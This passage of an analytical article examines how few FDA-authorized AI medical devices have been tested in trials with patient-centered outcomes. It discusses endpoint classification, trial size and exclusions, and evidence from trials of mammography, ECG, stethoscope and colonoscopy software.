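The abstract describes all 34 trials as prospective, but the paper's table lists four as retrospective. The abstract also gives a share of observational trials, which the table does not report because its study design rows cover only the timing of data collection. Readers of the main text therefore cannot check how many trials assigned patients to have the software used in their care, which matters most for judging whether the software caused a benefit.

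Twenty-five of the trials had 500 participants or fewer, which the authors treat as a weakness. Whether a trial that size is too small depends on what it is meant to measure. A few hundred cases can be enough to measure accuracy, as they were in the test of StrokeSENS LVO.

Outcome trials usually need more people, because most participants never have the event researchers are counting. Suppose one in ten heart patients normally returns to the hospital within a month, and HeartSift cuts this to one in twenty, a very large effect. A randomized trial with 250 patients in each group would have only a slightly better than even chance of a statistically significant result. A smaller, more realistic benefit would usually go undetected.

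Small trials also make it hard to compare groups of patients. Nine of the 34 reported any subgroup analysis. Five looked at sex, four at age and three at race or ethnicity, and none looked at language. If a trial had 300 people, of whom 100 had the disease and ten of those 100 belonged to an ethnic minority, the software's measured sensitivity for that minority would be based on ten people, and each missed case would lower it by ten percentage points. More subgroup analyses of such a trial would not add much knowledge, so the lack of them is partly a consequence of size.

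Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials (94 percent), which Abulibdeh and colleagues see as a source of bias. The concern is fair, since a company chooses what to measure and has an interest in the result. But their search method would have found mostly industry-sponsored trials anyway, because the program took its trial numbers from FDA pages about the companies' own applications, and a company is most likely to cite a study that it paid for. If a university had tested HeartSift independently after clearance, the search would have been unlikely to find that trial. The 94 percent share is therefore poor evidence about who studies AI devices in general, although it is good evidence about the trials behind applications.

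The paper states that most of the trials took place at single academic centers or in well-resourced health systems, and that performance in rural and community hospitals is largely unknown. This may well be true, but the paper's table counts countries, not hospitals. The paper's other concern, that the results may not carry over to health systems abroad, is better supported because 23 trials were confined to the United States.

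### Who could not take part

Nearly all the trials excluded children. Abulibdeh and colleagues also report that 42 percent of cardiovascular trials (five of 12) and 33 percent of radiology trials (one of three) excluded pregnant patients. With so few trials, a single one can change these percentages considerably. Exclusions of people with mental impairment and of people who did not speak English were most common in neurology, where each of the six trials accounts for 17 percentage points. Fewer trials excluded older adults by setting an upper age limit.

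Some of these exclusions are harmless. Tempus ECG-AF is for patients aged 65 or over, so a trial of it does not need to include children or pregnant women. Other exclusions may leave a device untested on patients who need it. The authors give the example of imaging and heart-monitoring devices whose makers left pregnant women out of testing, because of safety concerns or because pregnancy changes the body's normal readings. Doctors may then use the same devices in an obstetric emergency, when an accurate diagnosis is vital. Separating the harmless exclusions from the serious ones would require comparing each trial's entry criteria with the patients for whom the FDA authorized the device. The authors do not present that comparison in the main text.

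Excluding people who don't speak English is harder to justify on medical grounds. Researchers often do it for convenience, because their consent forms and questionnaires are in only one language. The exclusion may not affect the accuracy of software that reads scans, but it could matter a great deal for a device that relies on patients answering questions or following spoken instructions.

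## What counted as a patient outcome, and the three trials that qualified

The reviewers sorted the 34 registered trials into three classes by primary endpoint. A trial counted as a test of patient outcomes only if that endpoint directly reflected survival, major illness, hospitalization or readmission, daily functioning, quality of life or symptoms. HeartSift's readmission trial would qualify, but a trial of how accurately the program detects heart failure would not.

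### The three classes of endpoint

Abulibdeh and colleagues report that they set these definitions in advance, which guards against adjusting them after seeing the trials to get a more striking number.

| Class | Endpoints it includes | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-centered | Death or survival; major illness, such as stroke, heart attack or serious adverse events; hospitalization or readmission; validated quality-of-life scores; disability, everyday activities or return to work; symptoms that affect daily life | 3 (8.8%) |
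| Process | Workflow efficiency; length of stay without a direct link to a clinical event | 3 (8.8%) |
| Surrogate | Sensitivity, specificity or AUC; technical performance; physiological measurements without a link to clinical outcomes; specimen collection | 28 (82.4%) |

The patient-centered class includes quality-of-life measures such as the EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and mood. So a device could qualify even if its trial didn't measure deaths or hospital visits.

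The definition also covers serious adverse events, so a trial that measured only safety could qualify. For example, a company could use its device on 80 patients, with no comparison group, and count the serious complications. That trial would qualify even though it could not show that the device had helped anyone.

Of the 34 trials, 28 (82 percent) used a surrogate as their primary outcome. Most of these surrogates were probably measures of diagnostic accuracy, because only seven of the 34 trials had a task other than diagnosis or screening, so at least 21 of the 28 surrogate trials were about detecting or diagnosing something. In *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested*, a physician's commentary on the study, Ashoo (2026) incorrectly applies the 82 percent to the devices rather than the trials, and describes the outcome as diagnostic accuracy alone.

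*The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an analysis of 8,532 AI-related trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, also separates trials of an algorithm's performance from trials of clinical outcomes. A performance measure such as AUC is easy to distinguish from an outcome such as death, but many measurements fall somewhere between the two.

### Cancers found between screenings

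An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next scheduled screening. The reader missed some of these tumors on the earlier mammogram, while others grew afterwards. A trial could screen half the women with AI and compare the number of interval cancers in the two groups.

The definitions do not mention missed cancers as an endpoint. This endpoint fits best with the surrogates, because a missed cancer is a false negative and false negatives determine sensitivity. But a reviewer could reasonably object that cancer is at least as serious as a heart attack, which counts as major illness.

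Screening software does not stop a tumor from forming and can only change when someone finds it, so the objection is weaker than it looks. Even so, the number of interval cancers is a much better surrogate than the number of cancers found at screening. Software that detects many slow-growing tumors will find more cancers, but it won't help the women whose tumors would never have caused trouble. Interval cancers become rarer only if the software also catches tumors that would otherwise have been found before the next screening. Whether fewer women then die depends on how much the earlier treatment helps.

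### Time to stroke treatment

A hospital that installs a stroke alert might measure the minutes between a patient's arrival and the procedure to remove the clot. This is a process endpoint because it measures how quickly the staff work. A disability score three months later would be a patient-centered endpoint.

Ashoo would classify the first measure differently. In the commentary, Ashoo advises doctors to ask vendors for patient-centered endpoints such as faster treatment, deaths, readmissions and length of stay. There is a good argument for including faster treatment, because brain tissue dies while the artery is blocked, and a patient treated half an hour sooner has a better chance of recovering. Few doctors would wait for a new trial before trying to save that half hour.

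Average treatment time covers only the patients who were treated. If staff come to rely on the alert and the software misses a blockage, that patient may never have the procedure and so be left out of the average. The hospital's treatment time could improve while some of its patients did worse. A disability score for every stroke patient would include the patients the software missed.

### Blood pressure and blood sugar

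A trial of software that warns anesthesiologists when a patient's blood pressure is about to fall during surgery might use minutes of low blood pressure as its primary endpoint. A trial of software that recommends insulin doses might use HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. Both are physiological measurements, so they would normally be surrogate endpoints.

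However, the definition covers only physiological measurements "without linkage to clinical outcomes". This could mean that the trial itself did not connect the measurement to what happened to patients, or that no earlier research had done so. Under the second reading, blood pressure and HbA1c might not be surrogates, because doctors have linked both to serious complications. The first, stricter reading fits better with the requirement that a patient-centered endpoint reflect health directly.

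The strict reading is easier to defend for blood pressure during surgery. Patients whose pressure drops may have more complications because low pressure harms their organs, or because they were sicker to begin with. If the second explanation is right, a warning that prompts the anesthesiologist to give a drug will raise blood pressure without improving the patient's recovery, and the drug may have side effects.

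HbA1c is a harder case because it has a much stronger record. The FDA has approved many diabetes drugs based on trials that measured it, so the study's definition of a patient outcome is stricter than the standard the FDA sometimes applies to new drugs.

The same insulin program could also be classed differently if its makers chose another endpoint. Severe low blood sugar can make a person lose consciousness, so a trial that counted such episodes would probably qualify under serious adverse events, even if it enrolled the same people and followed them for the same time.

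### Length of stay

Abulibdeh and colleagues explicitly treat length of stay as a process measure unless it is directly linked to a clinical event. This is inconsistent with their proposed standards for future trials, which list length of stay as a patient-centered outcome, alongside mortality and quality of life.

Most patients want to go home, and a shorter stay often means a better recovery because complications keep people in the hospital. But it can also mean that the hospital needed the bed. Deaths can also shorten the average stay. If 100 patients would each have stayed six days but five of them die on the second day, the average falls to 5.8 days, which would look like a small gain in efficiency.

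Readmission also depends partly on local habits and on whether a bed is free, but it still counts as patient-centered. A patient who leaves a day early may be no healthier than one who stays, so readmission tracks health more closely than length of stay does, because patients who return to the hospital have usually become ill again.

### Death as a secondary endpoint

Under the study's definition, a trial with accuracy as its primary endpoint is a surrogate trial, even if it also recorded deaths as a secondary endpoint. The article's main text does not report how many of the other 31 trials recorded deaths, readmissions or quality of life as secondary endpoints.

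Looking only at the primary endpoint makes sense because a trial large enough to measure accuracy may be far too small to detect a difference in deaths. Testing secondary endpoints also raises the chance of a false positive. If a program has no effect on ten independent outcomes and researchers test each at the usual 5 percent threshold, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will look significant.

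Because of this choice, the count of three rests on a narrower definition than the article's title suggests. A device whose trial recorded deaths as a secondary endpoint was, in an ordinary sense, tested on a patient outcome, though not very well. A hospital would want to know about those deaths, especially if more occurred among patients whose doctors used the software.

Trials can also have more than one primary endpoint. If accuracy and readmission were both primary endpoints in HeartSift's trial, it would fit two classes. The counts for the three classes add up to 34, so each trial received one label, but the main text does not explain how the reviewers would have chosen between two that fit.

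### How far the definition affects the count

Ashoo would count some process measures as patient outcomes. If all of them counted, the total could rise from three devices to six, or 0.4 percent of the 1,357. Even the broadest definition could not raise it above 34, or 2.5 percent, because the study found no trials for the other devices. A different definition could therefore change the count of three considerably, but outcome trials would still be rare in the public records the study searched.

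The count could also be too high. Suppose researchers run HeartSift on 400 patients' ECGs and wait a year to see whether those with high scores die more often. This study tests the accuracy of a prediction, because the score does not affect anyone's care. But the registry entry might list the primary endpoint only as "death within 12 months", and a reviewer who relied on that entry would put the study in the patient-centered class.

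### What is known about the three trials

The article's main text and the coverage by AuntMinnie and ASCO AI in Oncology do not name the three devices, describe their functions, or give the trials' designs, exact sizes, endpoints or results.

A reader could use the dataset published with the article to identify the three trials. It includes each trial's registry number, specialty, size, design and locations. The article's description of the dataset does not mention a column for the primary endpoint, so the reader might have to look it up in all 34 registry records. A separate supplementary file, with sections on outcome classification and the characteristics of each trial, may be quicker to check.

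Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that buyers should ask a product's vendor for the trial's registration number and primary endpoint. A buyer can then classify the trial without relying on the reviewers' judgment.

The paper's other totals support only two firm deductions about the three patient-outcome trials. None of the devices tested is in anesthesiology, which had no registered trials, and industry sponsored at least one of the three trials, because only two of the 34 had any other kind of sponsor. Among all 34 trials, three were in radiology, three concerned treatment guidance, three had process endpoints and three reported results by race or ethnicity. Nothing in the main text indicates that the patient-outcome trials overlap with the radiology or treatment-guidance trials, and the process trials are a separate group by definition.

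The paper's statistics on exclusions cover all 34 trials, not just the three that measured patient outcomes. Ashoo presents several of them, including the exclusion of pregnant patients, as problems with the devices that "underwent examination for clinical outcomes", but the figures don't show whether any of the three trials excluded pregnant patients.

Abulibdeh and colleagues write in their conclusion that the three studies had "modest sample sizes and limited geographic diversity". They do not define "modest". Since they recommend at least 2,000 participants for future outcome trials, they might use the word for a trial of 1,000 people or for one of 100. Only the larger trial could rule out even a very large effect on deaths, and only if deaths were common enough.

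What the three trials measured is also less certain than the abstract implies. The abstract gives "mortality, morbidity, or readmissions" as examples of the outcomes, and much of the news coverage repeats that list. For the same three trials, the paper's table adds functional status and quality of life and leaves out readmissions. All three trials could have measured only quality of life and still met the definition, so the main text does not establish that anyone has tested even one of the devices for its effect on deaths.

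The finding also does not establish that any of the three devices helped patients. A trial could be counted without results, and apparently even while it was still recruiting. Any trial that has finished may have had a favorable, unfavorable or inconclusive result. The trials' designs are also unknown, and a favorable result from an observational study would not show that the software was the cause.

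## Why an accurate device may not improve health

Most of the 34 registered trials measured accuracy or another surrogate, and a good result in such a trial leads to better health only if several other things also go right. For HeartSift, the hypothetical heart failure program, the chain runs like this:

1. The output is correct, so a patient whom the program flags really has heart failure.
2. A doctor sees the flag and believes it.
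3. The patient's care changes, perhaps because the doctor orders a heart scan and prescribes a drug.
4. The new care works better than what the patient would otherwise have had.
5. The gain outweighs the harm from false alarms and from overdiagnosis, which means finding disease that would never have caused trouble.

A standalone accuracy test covers only the first step, and a reader study adds part of the second.

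### How the chain can break

Software can be less accurate on new images than on the stored images used to test it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). The software caught 54.1 percent of cancers, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting the results affect anyone's care. The new data differed so much from the old that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a case. They were checking for such differences, which a busy hospital may not do.

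Doctors may ignore a device's output even when it is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored hardly better than those who could not, with medians of 76 and 74 percent, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model and was never an FDA-authorized device.

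Doctors can also trust software too much. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the experimenters had made up. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than real software would be, so the experiment shows that radiologists can be misled but not how often this happens in a clinic.

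A doctor may believe a device's warning but not change the patient's care. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* reports a randomized trial of ECG software that looked for weak heart pumping in hospital inpatients. The obvious response to a warning is an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. But 17.1 percent of patients in the AI group had one, compared with 17.3 percent in the control group, and death rates did not differ significantly either. The software's FDA status is unclear. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating AI in Clinical Practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2023) mentions that doctors also did not prescribe more blood thinners when a program identified patients with atrial fibrillation who were at high risk of stroke.

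Even when care changes, patients may be no better off. Someone whom HeartSift correctly flags may already be taking the right drugs. Or the change may be too small to matter, which is hard to rule out without measuring patients' health. Sánchez describes a trial at four stroke centers that tested software for detecting blocked arteries and messaging the stroke team, a type of alert the FDA has authorized since 2018. Among 243 treated patients, the software made treatment start about 11 minutes earlier, but the researchers had made the trial large enough to compare treatment times but not recovery.

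Finally, AI can harm patients it isn't used on. Four endoscopy centers in Poland introduced software that spots growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. According to Sánchez, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the centers introduced the software, and in 22.4 percent of those they examined without it afterwards. The doctors may have become less vigilant. However, the study compared two three-month periods, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop. An ordinary trial of the software would miss this harm because it would compare procedures with and without AI over the same period.

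Because the benefit to patients is the product of several steps, improving another step can help more than improving accuracy. Suppose 100 patients with heart failure have an ECG. HeartSift flags 90 of them, and doctors follow up 60 percent of the flags. Half of the patients followed up were not already getting the right drugs, and the drugs prevent one readmission for every ten people treated. HeartSift then prevents 2.7 readmissions. Raising its sensitivity from 90 to 95 percent would prevent another 0.15, while persuading doctors to follow up 90 percent of the flags would prevent another 1.35.

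### What ten points of sensitivity are worth

Suppose 10,000 people are screened for a disease that 50 of them have. Doctors find 40 of the 50 cases (80 percent sensitivity), and AI software helps them find five more (90 percent). If earlier treatment saves one in ten of these additional patients, the software prevents one death for every 20,000 people screened.

If specificity also falls by one percentage point, about 100 more of the 9,950 people without the disease get false alarms. For each death avoided, about 200 healthy people need further tests, such as a second image or a biopsy.

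The same change in accuracy can be a much better bargain under other assumptions:

| People with the disease, out of 10,000 | Extra patients saved by earlier treatment | Extra cases found | Deaths avoided | Extra false alarms | False alarms per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 100 | 200 |
| 50 | 1 in 2 | 5 | 2.5 | 100 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 9 |

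The first two rows describe screening of people who feel well, and the last might describe people who arrive at a hospital with symptoms. The software's sensitivity and specificity are the same in all three, so a buyer can't judge from them alone whether the software is worth having.

The example also shows why researchers who study screening rarely use death as the primary endpoint. If 20 of the 50 people with the disease would otherwise die, a trial would need about 12 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a death per 10,000. Researchers therefore measure an outcome that happens sooner and more often.

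### Mammography in Sweden

MASAI, the largest randomized trial of AI in cancer screening, had interval cancers, those found between screenings, as its primary endpoint. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two kinds of screening. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious spots.

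The software was version 1.7 of Transpara, an FDA-cleared product, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so American clinics would add the software to a different system from the one in the trial.

Radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups.

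Over the next two years, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group. That is 12 percent fewer per woman screened, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial aimed to show that the rate with AI was at most 20 percent higher, and it did. It did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) states that it does.

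According to ecancer's article, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. But the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The women were randomly assigned, so about the same number in each group should have had cancer. Yet after two years, doctors had diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group.

Some of this gap may be due to chance. The rest must be cancers that women in the control group also had but nobody had yet found. Many of these would presumably be found at a later screening, in which case the software led to a diagnosis a couple of years earlier and may have made treatment easier. Others might never have caused symptoms, and women with those cancers were treated unnecessarily.

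Overdiagnosis also inflates sensitivity, the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. If the 76 extra cancers were all harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93, no woman would have benefited, but sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8 to 78.4 percent.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* is more optimistic. It argues that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. Their invasiveness supports this argument, because the classic overdiagnosed breast cancer is in situ, meaning it has not spread into surrounding tissue. Gommers and colleagues found that AI improved sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), though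 these numbers are small. However, a tumor that grows too slowly to cause harm would also be small and confined to the breast.

The next round of screening could help show whether the software found dangerous cancers early or led to overdiagnosis. Finding dangerous cancers early should leave fewer to be found in the AI group in that round, while overdiagnosis would not. Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

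The trial is still very good evidence for a health service short of radiologists. It shows that one radiologist with software can safely replace two for most women, at least as measured by interval cancers and at clinics like those in the trial. The claim that the software helps women live longer is plausible but has much weaker support.

### An ECG alert that reduced deaths

Researchers in Taiwan tested whether an AI alert reduced deaths. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 15,965 hospital patients, under the care of 39 physicians, to an intervention or control group. The software used an ordinary ECG to estimate each patient's risk of dying. In the intervention group, the physician received the AI report, plus a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the intervention group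 had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the control group, or about one death avoided for every 140 patients.

The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, whose risk of death was 31 percent lower with the alert. This pattern would be expected if the alert caused the benefit, because physicians received no warning about the other patients. High-risk patients in the intervention group also received more intensive care, which may explain their better survival.

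However, the overall reduction in risk only just reached statistical significance, with a confidence interval of 1 to 30 percent. Among high-risk patients, 0.2 percent died of heart disease with the alert and 2.4 percent without it. That reduction, more than 90 percent, is hard to believe. About a tenth of patients had high-risk ECGs, so the figures probably reflect one or two deaths with the alert and about 20 without it.

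*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, an August 2026 review, notes that the trial's researchers randomized individual patients, not physicians. The same physicians therefore probably treated patients in both groups. If a flagged patient got the last intensive care bed because of an alert, a patient in the control group may have gone without one. The trial would then overstate the benefit of using the alert for every patient. Randomizing whole hospitals would avoid this problem.

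The National Defense Medical Center in Taiwan has licensed the software to Quanta Computer, and Lin, Liu and colleagues disclose that many of them could profit from its use outside the country's military hospitals. It is unclear whether the FDA has authorized the software.

No other randomized trial in the August 2026 review reported fewer deaths as its primary result. A second trial in another country would therefore be valuable, particularly because Lin, Liu and colleagues do not know exactly how the alert saved lives.

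### A stethoscope that doctors seldom used

The FDA cleared the Eko Low Ejection Fraction Tool through the 510(k) route on 28 March 2024 (FDA, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2024). The tool runs on a digital stethoscope that records heart sounds and a brief ECG. *Automated Detection of Reduced Ejection Fraction Using an ECG-Enabled Digital Stethoscope* reports a sensitivity of 77.5 percent and a specificity of 78.3 percent for detecting weak pumping, which is decent for a 15-second examination.

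*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) tested Eko's stethoscope in British primary care. The trial randomly assigned 96 practices, with about 702,000 patients, to receive AI stethoscopes and training, while 109 practices, with about 851,000 patients, carried on as usual. The stethoscopes also had algorithms for atrial fibrillation and heart valve disease.

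After a year, the practices with the stethoscopes had not diagnosed more heart failure than practices without them. Their rate of diagnosis was 6 percent lower, with a confidence interval from 14 percent lower to 2 percent higher. They also had not diagnosed more cases before patients were hospitalized.

The main reason was low use. The 972 clinicians who used the device recorded 12,725 examinations, or about one a month each. Even if no patient had more than one examination, clinicians used the stethoscopes on fewer than 2 percent of the patients in those practices, too few for any level of accuracy to make much difference to the total. By the end of the year, 70 percent of the practices had stopped using the stethoscopes or used them infrequently, according to Digital Health's *AI stethoscope study published in The Lancet* (2026). Kelshiker blamed the extra steps in each appointment and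 poor integration with electronic health records.

The researchers maintain that the device works when doctors use it. Patients examined with it were more than twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure as patients who were not, and about 3.5 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation (Euronews, 2025). *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf, Imperial College London) presents this as a sign that the device performed well and that low uptake limited its effect.

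This comparison is much weaker than the randomized one because the protocol let clinicians decide when to use the stethoscope. A doctor is more likely to use it when a patient is short of breath, and such patients would have had more diagnoses anyway. The doctors were probably choosing patients whom they already suspected of having heart disease. About two-thirds of the people whom the stethoscope flagged for heart failure turned out not to have it. At the accuracy measured earlier, that proportion implies that roughly one in eight of the people examined had the condition, many times the rate in an ordinary practice.

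Better evidence comes from a smaller trial that screened women for heart failure related to pregnancy. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that researchers randomly assigned 1,232 women to usual care or to screening with an AI stethoscope and ECG. They found weak pumping of the heart in 4.1 percent of the screened group and 2.0 percent of the usual-care group. The device can evidently find disease that doctors would otherwise miss, provided someone makes sure they use it. These detection rates don't show whether screening made the women healthier.

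### Small growths in colonoscopy

An adenoma is a benign growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors remove the adenomas they see during a colonoscopy, and AI can help doctors find them by drawing a box around suspicious spots on the live video. The usual measure of success is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

AI clearly raises this rate. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combines 48 randomized trials with a total of 38,986 patients and reports a relative increase of 15 percent with GI Genius, which the FDA authorized through the De Novo route in 2021. There is also good reason to think the detection rate matters. Each additional percentage point is associated with a 3 percent lower risk of cancer before the next examination, according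 to research cited by Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*.

A doctor with a high adenoma detection rate is probably careful in general and so finds more of everything, including the growths most likely to become cancer. Software can raise the rate by finding mostly tiny growths. In an analysis of more than 30,000 participants, cited in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent, but detection of advanced growths, which are more dangerous, rose only from 11.5 to 12.7 percent. The link between higher detection rates and less cancer may therefore not hold for the detections that AI adds.

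Hsu and colleagues' own trial, published in April 2026, illustrates this. Its final analysis included 1,356 patients at four Taiwanese hospitals whose doctors already had high detection rates. Doctors found adenomas in 58.5 percent of patients with AI and 53.3 percent without it, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. They found more adenomas of 5 millimeters or less with AI, an average of 0.91 per patient compared with 0.75 without it. The average for advanced adenomas was nearly the same, 0.26 with AI and 0.24 without it. The trial used a system called aetherAI Endo, whose FDA status is unclear.

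Finding the extra adenomas also means more follow-up colonoscopies. Under American guidelines, 10.4 percent of patients in the AI group should return for one in three to five years, compared with 7.2 percent of the control group. If the extra growths were harmless, the additional patients would undergo an unpleasant procedure, with a small risk of injury, for no benefit. But AI raised the detection rate of less experienced doctors from 47.9 to 58.0 percent, so a hospital with many trainees might reasonably decide differently about using it than one staffed by experts.

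Medical panels disagree about whether such evidence justifies using the software. The Hospitalist (2025) reported that the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against it, because the evidence on long-term outcomes was of very low certainty. The BMJ's panel, which worked from the same systematic review, recommended against it. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy weakly recommends it, citing a possible small reduction in cancer and deaths. The panels disagree mostly about how much a small and uncertain benefit is worth to a patient who may need more colonoscopies, so another trial of detection rates would not settle the question.

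### What the counts of trials show

Randomized trials of medical AI usually have favorable results. Han and colleagues searched for those published from 2018 to August 2023. Their preprint lists 84 trials, 69 of them with a favorable primary result, and the journal version lists 86, 70 of them favorable. The search covered AI with or without FDA authorization.

Of the 84 trials, 46 had a primary endpoint related to diagnostic accuracy, so the 80 percent success rate mainly supports the widely accepted claim that AI helps doctors detect abnormalities. The median trial had 359 patients, and 52 of the 84 took place at a single center. Thirty-five trials were in colonoscopy and related fields, and four groups ran 24 of those. Han and colleagues warn that publication bias probably inflated the success rate.

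No trial of medical AI had deaths as its primary endpoint until 2024. In *When medical AI is lifesaving*, Eric Topol, one of Han's co-authors, recounts that he looked at 88 published trials shortly before the Taiwanese ECG results appeared and found none with that endpoint. Research has continued quickly since then, and the newer colonoscopy analysis alone includes 48 trials, more than the 35 that Han and colleagues found in all of gastroenterology. But these are mostly trials of detection, so the evidence on accuracy has grown much faster than the evidence on health.

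The counts also provide little information about harm. Sánchez points out that researchers usually make trials large enough to detect a benefit but seldom large enough to detect harm, so a shortage of strong evidence of harm is only weak evidence of safety.

### When accuracy is enough

Doctors often accept a new test without an outcome trial. A new blood sugar meter that gives the same readings as the old one doesn't need such a trial, because doctors already know what a high reading means and how to treat it. The same reasoning can apply to AI. If trials have already shown that treating a disease works, and software finds that same disease as well as a doctor or sooner, an outcome trial would mostly test the treatment again. It would also take years, during which some patients would go without a better test.

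Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, is probably the best example. Laser treatment and injections can prevent much of the vision loss, but many people with diabetes don't have regular eye examinations. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorized through the De Novo route in 2018, detects the condition without a specialist reading the images. Sánchez describes a study of 900 people with diabetes in which the device had a sensitivity of 87.2 percent and a specificity of 90.7 percent. Han and colleagues mention a trial in which patients who received an AI result immediately were more likely to follow up on a referral than those who waited for a clinician to grade their images. Given evidence of both accuracy and follow-up, it would be odd to insist on a trial that counts cases of blindness.

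Heart attacks are a similar case. Doctors know that they should open a completely blocked heart artery as soon as possible. In a randomized trial of 43,234 patients in Taiwan, ECG software cut the median time from arrival to that procedure from 96 to 82 minutes, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. Few cardiologists would want proof that treating patients 14 minutes sooner is worthwhile. The software's FDA status is unclear.

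The argument holds only if, among other conditions, the software finds the same kind of disease that patients had in the treatment trials. Tiny adenomas don't meet this condition if most of them would never become cancer. Predictions of future disease don't meet it either. For example, blood thinners prevent strokes in people who have atrial fibrillation, but Tempus ECG-AF identifies people at high risk of developing it.

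Doctors must also act on the software's output as they would on any other diagnosis. The British stethoscope trial did not meet this condition, even though heart failure has well-established treatments. And the software must be accurate with the hospital's own patients and equipment, which the Google researchers could not assume even within one national screening program.

Lastly, false alarms must not increase enough to cancel the gain. This condition is easiest to meet when the software replaces an existing test at the same threshold, or when many of the people tested are sick. It is hardest to meet in screening healthy people.

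IDx-DR comes close to meeting all these conditions. The Taiwanese mortality alert doesn't, because a high risk of dying is not a diagnosis and has no standard treatment. Only a trial could show whether physicians would find a useful way to act on the prediction, however accurate it was.

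## What the count of three can miss

The headline figure of 0.2 percent is three devices with outcome trials divided by 1,357 FDA authorizations. The true share is higher if the search missed outcome trials, or if the 1,357 include repeat entries or devices for which nobody would expect an outcome trial.

### Trials run after clearance or abroad

The study's search relied on NCT numbers in FDA documents, so it could easily miss a trial that a university ran after clearance. It could not find a trial registered only in another country's registry, because such a trial has no NCT number.

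The 34 trials show signs of this problem. Abulibdeh and colleagues list none that ran solely in one country outside the United States. But MASAI, the mammography trial, ran only in Sweden, and TRICORDER, the stethoscope trial, only in Britain. The products they tested, Transpara and Eko's heart failure tool, are both on the FDA's list. The study missed both trials, unless one of them is the one trial whose location is unknown or the researchers used "international" for any trial abroad.

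Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an early analysis of MASAI in their introduction, when they mention AI that helps radiologists read mammograms, but MASAI is not among the 34. This may be because they searched PubMed for product names and found registered trials only through the FDA's documents.

Neither trial would necessarily have raised the count of three, because their measures fit best in the surrogate class. MASAI's primary endpoint was cancers found between screenings, and TRICORDER looked for new diagnoses of heart failure. Including them would have raised the number of devices with a registered trial from 34 to 36. Both would still have been important additions because they are large randomized trials, and most of the 34 were observational.

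### HeartFlow's coronary CT analysis

PRECISE is a better candidate for a missed outcome trial. It tested software from the American company HeartFlow that uses a CT scan to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart, a measure called FFR-CT. Doctors can also examine the arteries with an invasive angiogram, which involves threading a catheter into them. The FDA's list has seven entries for HeartFlow's software, dated from January 2016 to July 2025.

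In *Comparison of an Initial Risk-Based Testing Strategy vs Usual Testing*, Douglas, Nanna and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned patients with stable chest pain and suspected coronary artery disease to usual testing or a new plan. Under the plan, patients at minimal risk put off testing, and the others had a CT scan, with FFR-CT in selected cases. The trial had 2,103 patients, according to *Non-invasive physiological assessment of coronary artery obstruction on coronary computed tomography angiography*, a review that mistakenly calls it PROMISE.

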